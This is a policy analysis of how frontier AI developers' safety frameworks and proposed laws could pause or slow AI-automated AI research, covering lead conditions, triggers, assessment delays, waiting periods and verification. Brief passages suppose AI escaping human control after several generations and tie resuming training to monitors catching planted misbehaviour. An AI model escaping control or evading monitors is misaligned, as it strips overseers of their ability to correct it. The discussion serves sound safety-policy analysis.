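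At High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before it deploys a model, but it can keep training the next one. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to promising a pause, but the pause could start very late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace before the speed condition applied.

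The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework does not define adequate safeguards at the Critical level, and that OpenAI itself certifies which level it has reached. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and hacking, but none tested it for self-improvement. These terms may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the attack.

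Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has critical levels for machine-learning research. In the September 2025 version, a model reached one of them if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reached another if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost. Google kept critical levels for research when it updated the framework in April 2026.

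The company then conducts a safety case review, in which it has to show that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research levels. That could interrupt the feedback loop directly, but a failed review would stop the company from using a model widely without stopping it from training the next one. Google DeepMind also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review of the update, finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with limited outside accountability.

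All three companies set their main research thresholds at a point where AI has already changed the pace or the staffing of research. None of them has promised a general halt before then.

### The lead condition

Before February 2026, reaching a higher threshold could oblige Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new policy has an appendix on competitors, and if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over them, it no longer promises to pause.

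GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives Anthropic's main reason for the change. Catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer, so a careful company that slowed down alone could let less careful ones take the lead. It would also lose influence over safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had let people think of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had reserved the right to do so if rivals made no similar commitments. A commenter there replied that the old text was unconditional and that the change is therefore massive.

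Both points have some merit. A promise that a company can rewrite is weaker than it looks, but the company still has some reason to keep it, because breaking it in public is embarrassing. With a lead condition, Anthropic can carry on without breaking a promise. It has also made clear that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but a rival can't rely on that as it could on a promise to pause.

The lead condition is a sensible answer to the compounding argument. A developer far ahead of its rivals can pause for some time and still stay ahead, so the promise to pause applies only when keeping it is relatively safe. If automation gave one developer a rapidly growing lead, the condition would bind that developer more firmly over time.

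But pausing also shrinks the lead that obliges the developer to pause. Suppose the promise lapses once the lead is no longer significant, and the rival keeps its pace while the leader halts completely. Then the leader has to pause for at most its initial lead minus the smallest lead that counts as significant.

| Leader's lead | Longest pause if 3 months is significant | Longest pause if 6 months is significant |
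|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | none | none |
| 4 months | 1 month | none |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 16 months | 13 months | 10 months |

The median time a model has spent at the top of the ECI is seven weeks, and the lead in the earlier example where only the leader automates its research is 16 months.

When several developers are close together, a policy that requires a pause only from a developer with a significant lead binds none of them. Suppose three companies have this policy and count three months as a significant lead. The second company is six weeks behind the first, and the third is three months behind the first. The first company doesn't have to pause because its nearest rival is too close, and the other two don't have to because they have no lead. All three could agree that their models were dangerous and keep working without breaking a promise.

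Automation wouldn't change this if it sped up all three equally, because they would stay the same number of months apart. The condition would then not bind when a month of delay could be most valuable for safety.

A developer that judges its lead by rivals' public models might overestimate it and pause when it shouldn't. But if the developer has to be certain of its lead before pausing, it can always avoid a pause by arguing that a rival might be hiding progress. A lead condition therefore needs to state the required lead in months and name an evaluator with access to internal information from more than one company.

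OpenAI's framework has a related exception that allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. If every company has an exception like this, the least careful one can weaken the commitments of all the others.

### What to measure

A good trigger would respond quickly to automation and be hard for the developer to influence. No available measure does both well.

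| Possible trigger | Delay in measurement | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI | Weeks | Count a project as led by a person because someone signed it off |
| Measured research speed-up | Several months | Choose a fast baseline period, leave out the best internal models, or credit the gains to chips and staff |
| Scores on research tasks | Days or weeks after training | Test the model without the tools and prompts that bring out its best work |
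| Share of compute spent on AI researchers | Days | Book the agents' work as product development, or run it on outside servers |
| Perplexity | Almost none during pretraining | Gain capability in reinforcement learning, which the score can miss |

The measured speed-up is closest to what matters for a pause, but it is slow to detect. Suppose a developer's pace doubles from 15 to 30 ECI points a year, which adds 1.25 points a month beyond the old trend. If the standard error of its ECI score is three points, the difference takes almost five months to reach two standard errors, and the developer gains 12 points in that time. The full delay is longer, because researchers finish their work some time before anyone can test the resulting model.

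In the first filing for its share sale, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

The share of compute spent on AI researchers is much quicker to measure, since a developer's own systems record which jobs run on its chips. But it can rise very fast. OpenAI's figure for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. If the trigger were set at 10% of research compute, the share could reach 20% by the time the company had read last month's records and called a meeting. A large share also doesn't prove that the AI researchers are doing anything useful.

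One advantage of task scores is that evaluators can obtain them before staff start using a model. But the scores can be too low even if nobody cheats. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting better answers, such as letting the model reason step by step. Newer models may also do so well on a fixed set of tasks that the scores no longer distinguish between them.

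Anthropic's index of research led by AI is easy to understand but depends on what counts as leading. OpenAI prefers perplexity combined with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also measures a model's general capability and is a poor measure of how much research the company has handed over to it.

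A combination of these measures would be harder to game than any one of them. A company could book its agents' computing time under another heading, for example, but would then have trouble explaining high task scores and fast progress with apparently so few agents.

A developer that judges itself will find it easier to admit that it has reached a threshold if the resulting pause would do it little harm. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold with burdensome consequences. Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold discussed here nine months after it removed the automatic pause. Its research had also sped up in the meantime, so the change of policy may not be the reason. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, has had to approve the company's choice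 of outside reviewers. That makes the reviews more independent, but Anthropic still decides whether it has met the threshold.

### Allowing for the delay

If capability doubles every T months and d months pass between reaching a threshold and starting the pause, the developer passes the threshold by a factor of

2^(d ÷ T).

If capability doubles every four months and an assessment takes two months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(2 ÷ 4), or about 1.4, during the assessment. A developer that meant to stop at 100 units of capability would stop at about 141.

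METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic shows how long the delay can be. On 5 November, METR published its judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, but that judgement was about Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier.

| Delay before the pause | Overshoot if capability doubles every 4 months | Overshoot if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
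| 11 weeks | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 16 weeks | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 16 times |

The last row applies if a developer tests its models only every six months, crosses the threshold just after a test and then needs two months for the assessment. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024, partly to avoid rushed work.

The simplest remedy is to set the trigger lower. The developer in the example should begin its assessment at 71 units if it wants to stop at 100 after a two-month delay. An early version of Anthropic's policy included such a margin, meant to cover a sixfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold margin lasts about nine months, just enough for the eight-month delay in the table. At 50-fold a year it lasts five and a half months, which isn't enough. A fixed margin therefore covers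 a shorter delay as research speeds up. Anthropic also admitted that it could not yet predict confidently how far a model was from a threshold.

Another remedy is to restrict some work during the assessment. Halting all work for two months would use up half of a four-month lead, possibly over a false alarm. Keeping the newest model out of capabilities research would use up much less of the lead, because staff could still use the previous model.

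### A possible clause

A commitment built on these points could have the following terms:

- **Measures:** The developer reports each week what share of its research compute goes to AI researchers. An evaluator runs private research tasks on every new model before staff use it for research.
- **Level:** Both triggers are about 30% below the level at which the developer wants to stop, with a larger margin if progress speeds up.
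- **Judge:** An outside evaluator, whom the company's management cannot dismiss, decides within two months.
- **Work that stops:** The newest model stays out of capabilities research as soon as either measure reaches its trigger. If the evaluator can't rule out that the developer has reached the dangerous level, training of more capable models stops too.
- **End:** Training resumes when the developer's monitors catch an agreed share of planted misbehaviour.

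The numbers are illustrative. Nobody yet knows which share of compute or which task score marks a dangerous level, so the developer would have to choose a cautious figure and publish its reasons for any later change.

The clause could still include a lead condition if that condition applied only to the halt in training. Closely matched developers would then at least have to keep their newest models out of research during the assessment. That would be easier for all of them than a halt, but a company that made no such promise would still gain on them.

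## Lowering the cost with rules that bind rivals

A developer that pauses loses ground only to rivals that keep working. If its close rivals stop at the same time and for just as long, they all give up progress, but each resumes as far ahead or behind as it was before.

### Who has to take part

Suppose company A is seven weeks ahead of company B and four months ahead of company C. All three progress at the same pace, and none copies the others. The table shows where they stand after a complete three-month halt.

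| Who halts | B's position | C's position |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.4 months ahead of A | 1 month behind A |
| A and B | 1.6 months behind A | 1 month behind A |
| All three | 1.6 months behind A | 4 months behind A |

If B joins the pause, A keeps first place, but C gains three months on both and passes B. If A and B stopped for five months, C would pass A too. A group can therefore pause for about as long as its lead over the best outside developer before it loses first place. If every US frontier company took part, they could pause for as long as their lead over Chinese developers, perhaps seven months. If Google stayed out, the limit might be only a few weeks.

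How the pause starts also matters. Companies that all stop on the same date keep their order. But if each company has to stop when it reaches a certain level of capability, the leader stops first while the others keep catching up. The leader then keeps its lead only if each rival has to wait as long as it did after reaching that level. If the leader publishes the safety methods that allowed it to continue, its rivals' pauses may be shorter.

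### How a waiting period slows the loop

Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, staff can't use a new frontier model to make future models more capable for the first two weeks after training it. They can still use it for safety and security research if the company has confirmed it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei asks for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

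If a developer needs G days to build each generation of models and then has to wait w days before using it, a full cycle takes G + w days. If nothing else advances during the wait, the loop slows by

w ÷ (G + w).

With a 75-day wait and 120-day generations, that is 75 ÷ 195, or 38%.

| Waiting period | Slowdown with 120-day generations | Slowdown with 30-day generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 32% |
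| 60 days | 33% | 67% |
| 75 days | 38% | 71% |
| 90 days | 43% | 75% |

The same wait slows a developer much more once automation has shortened its cycle. With a 75-day wait, a developer could complete at most about five generations a year, however fast its research became.

A common waiting period also affects companies differently. Suppose the leader needs 30 days for a generation and its rival needs 60. Without a wait, the leader completes two generations for each of the rival's. With a 75-day wait per generation, their cycles take 105 and 135 days, so the leader completes only about 1.3. It stays ahead but loses most of the growth in its lead that automation would have added. The leader would therefore have reason to oppose the rule if it wanted a decisive advantage, and to support it if it only feared being overtaken.

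### Research that continues during the wait

These figures overstate the effect, because staff can keep working with older models. If the previous model makes research 1.7 times as fast and the new one would make it twice as fast, research during the wait runs at 85% (1.7 ÷ 2) of the pace it would have with the new model.

If q is that fraction, each wait of w days delays the developer by (1 − q) × w days, as long as the wait ends before the next generation is ready. With 120-day generations and a q of 85%, a 75-day wait delays the developer by about 11 days. With 30-day generations, the wait is longer than a generation, so staff have to spend part of their time working with a model two generations old. The next table assumes that going back a second generation multiplies the pace by q again.

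| Pace with the previous model | 75-day wait, 120-day generations | 75-day wait, 30-day generations |
|---|---|---|
| No progress at all | 38% slower | 71% slower |
| 50% | 24% slower | 54% slower |
| 85% | 9% slower | 26% slower |

The effect still grows as generations get shorter, but it is far smaller if each new model is only slightly better for research than the last. Small experiments that don't need the new model also reduce the effect of the wait. Researchers could also use the wait to prepare a list of ideas for the new model to work through on the first day.

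To be generous to Anthropic, Häggström makes the opposite assumption, that nothing advances during the waits. He also supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations, so the 14-day rule delays the escape by 6 × 14, or 84 days. If research with older models continued at 85% of the usual pace, the same six waits would delay it by only about 13 days.

The rule must also define what counts as a new model. Amodei's legal wait would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by advancing in steps too small to qualify. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

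Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that automating research tasks will lead to an intelligence explosion. But he considers a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, a good target for regulation, and a more tractable one than computing power or superintelligence. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research and thinks this helps them stay in control, a protection that a closed loop would remove.

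### Why Anthropic chose 14 days

If only one company adopted a 75-day wait, it could lose a seven-week lead before the first wait ended. With 14-day waits between 120-day generations, it would lose at most 38 days a year. The actual loss would be smaller, since research continues during the waits.

Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the short period to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei presents it as an experiment, so rivals can't count on it lasting.

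Häggström objects that Anthropic won't accept the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. His view is one side of a debate about whether the companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against the idea in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote replies.

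The calculation helps separate two claims, though it can't settle a moral question. A company that stops alone loses its position, and its rivals may reach the dangerous level anyway. But if its decision persuades governments to stop the others, the result could resemble a joint pause. How likely that is depends more on politics than on the speed of research.

thezvi would like Amodei to state whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. A pause by everyone would remove his worry about authoritarian states getting ahead. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he thinks companies can build it safely, would remain.

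### What the proposed law would require

Amodei wants Congress to regulate only companies at or near the frontier. His outline has five parts:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
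- Every company admits outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
- Significantly more capable models stay out of capabilities research for the waiting period, with an exception for safety work.
- Regulators can stop the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

For the last part, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, but he prefers thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for them. He leaves the values to a qualified agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

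The law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Of the five parts, only the waiting period would slow the loop by a predictable amount. The power to block training could impose a full halt, but companies can't estimate how much they would lose until they know the thresholds.

### How far the joint proposals have got

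In June 2026, Anthropic asked AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask it to slow anything. One signatory, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate", according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

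In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Competition law makes the second difficult, because rivals that agree to slow down may look like a cartel. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

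Altman promised to admit evaluators at OpenAI too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. President Trump dismissed the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that the accord's terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those terms limits how fast a company can do research.

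The United States and China also announced a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). These measures could help both governments recognise a danger, but they don't commit either government to a pause.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They want common standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. But UA.News points out that they don't explain what governments would do or what would happen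 to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

By early December 2026, the heads of both companies that had paused wanted shared rules, but those rules existed only in outline. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

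### Checking that rivals comply

A shared pause protects a company only if it can tell whether the others are pausing. A waiting period is easier to check than a general promise to slow down. An evaluator inside the company would need to know when training ended, which jobs used the new model afterwards, and whether those jobs were safety research. The last is the hardest to judge, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

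The main weakness of any such rule is research that outsiders can't see. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to people familiar with internal debates, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than anything they have shipped. A rule that applied only at release wouldn't cover these models, which is why Amodei wants risk assessments when internal use begins. Embedded evaluators could check the records if they got the full access the companies promised.

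thezvi also doubts that written risk reports would stop a company determined to evade the rules. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and keeps another as its own policy.

Checking compliance in another country is harder still, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its laboratories. IFP therefore recommends developing technology to verify what AI chips are doing. It wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that would build prototypes, set up hardware for testing them and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Prize competitions and government research programmes would support the work. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring computing power without the other country's cooperation.

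These are preparations for an agreement. IFP has not concluded that governments should slow AI now, and it favours measures that would be useful even if automated research proved less dangerous than people fear. One of its tests for a policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. A waiting period that bound only companies willing to admit evaluators would fail that test.

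### Developers outside the law

An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. How much this matters depends on the size of the US lead and how much the wait slows research. Suppose the lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep up the pace that US companies would have had without a 75-day wait. If US research stopped during the waits, the lead would last about 18 months with 120-day generations and 10 months with 30-day ones. If research with older models continued at 85% of the usual pace, the lead would last almost seven years with 120-day generations and 27 months with 30-day ones.

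Chinese developers that learn from US models would also slow down, so the lead might last longer, but it might be shorter if those developers automated their own research or stole a model.

Amodei answers the objection by proposing to combine the waiting period with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad. thezvi agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* similarly treats domestic regulation as more feasible than international restraint, although its author is fairly pessimistic about both.

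A domestic rule therefore seems unlikely to use up the lead within a year or so, even on unfavourable assumptions, and it could start before any agreement with China. Leaving the rule unchanged while generations got shorter would be risky, because the same 75-day wait would use up the lead almost twice as fast. The agency would need the power to shorten the wait as well as extend it.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

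Critics also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that hold back its competitors. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accused the company in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. After the November essay, one critic alleged on social media that Anthropic had missed its training schedule and wanted the law to make everyone else wait.

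The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while people are debating AI rules in the open and are already wary of the industry. That makes capture harder, but the leaked bill shows that companies do help write the rules. Exempting smaller firms spares start-ups the cost of compliance until they approach the frontier. Among the frontier companies, the one with the shortest research cycle would lose the most from a common waiting period. If that company is Anthropic, the rule would limit it more than its rivals.

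Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An official with the power to block one company's training run but allow another's could decide which company led the industry.

Amodei wants regulators to follow clear procedures when they block a model, and IFP warns against creating powers that governments are likely to misuse. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less discretion than capability thresholds, because it applies to every qualifying model for the same number of days. If any extension also had to cover every frontier company at once, the regulator could slow the industry without deciding which company leads it.
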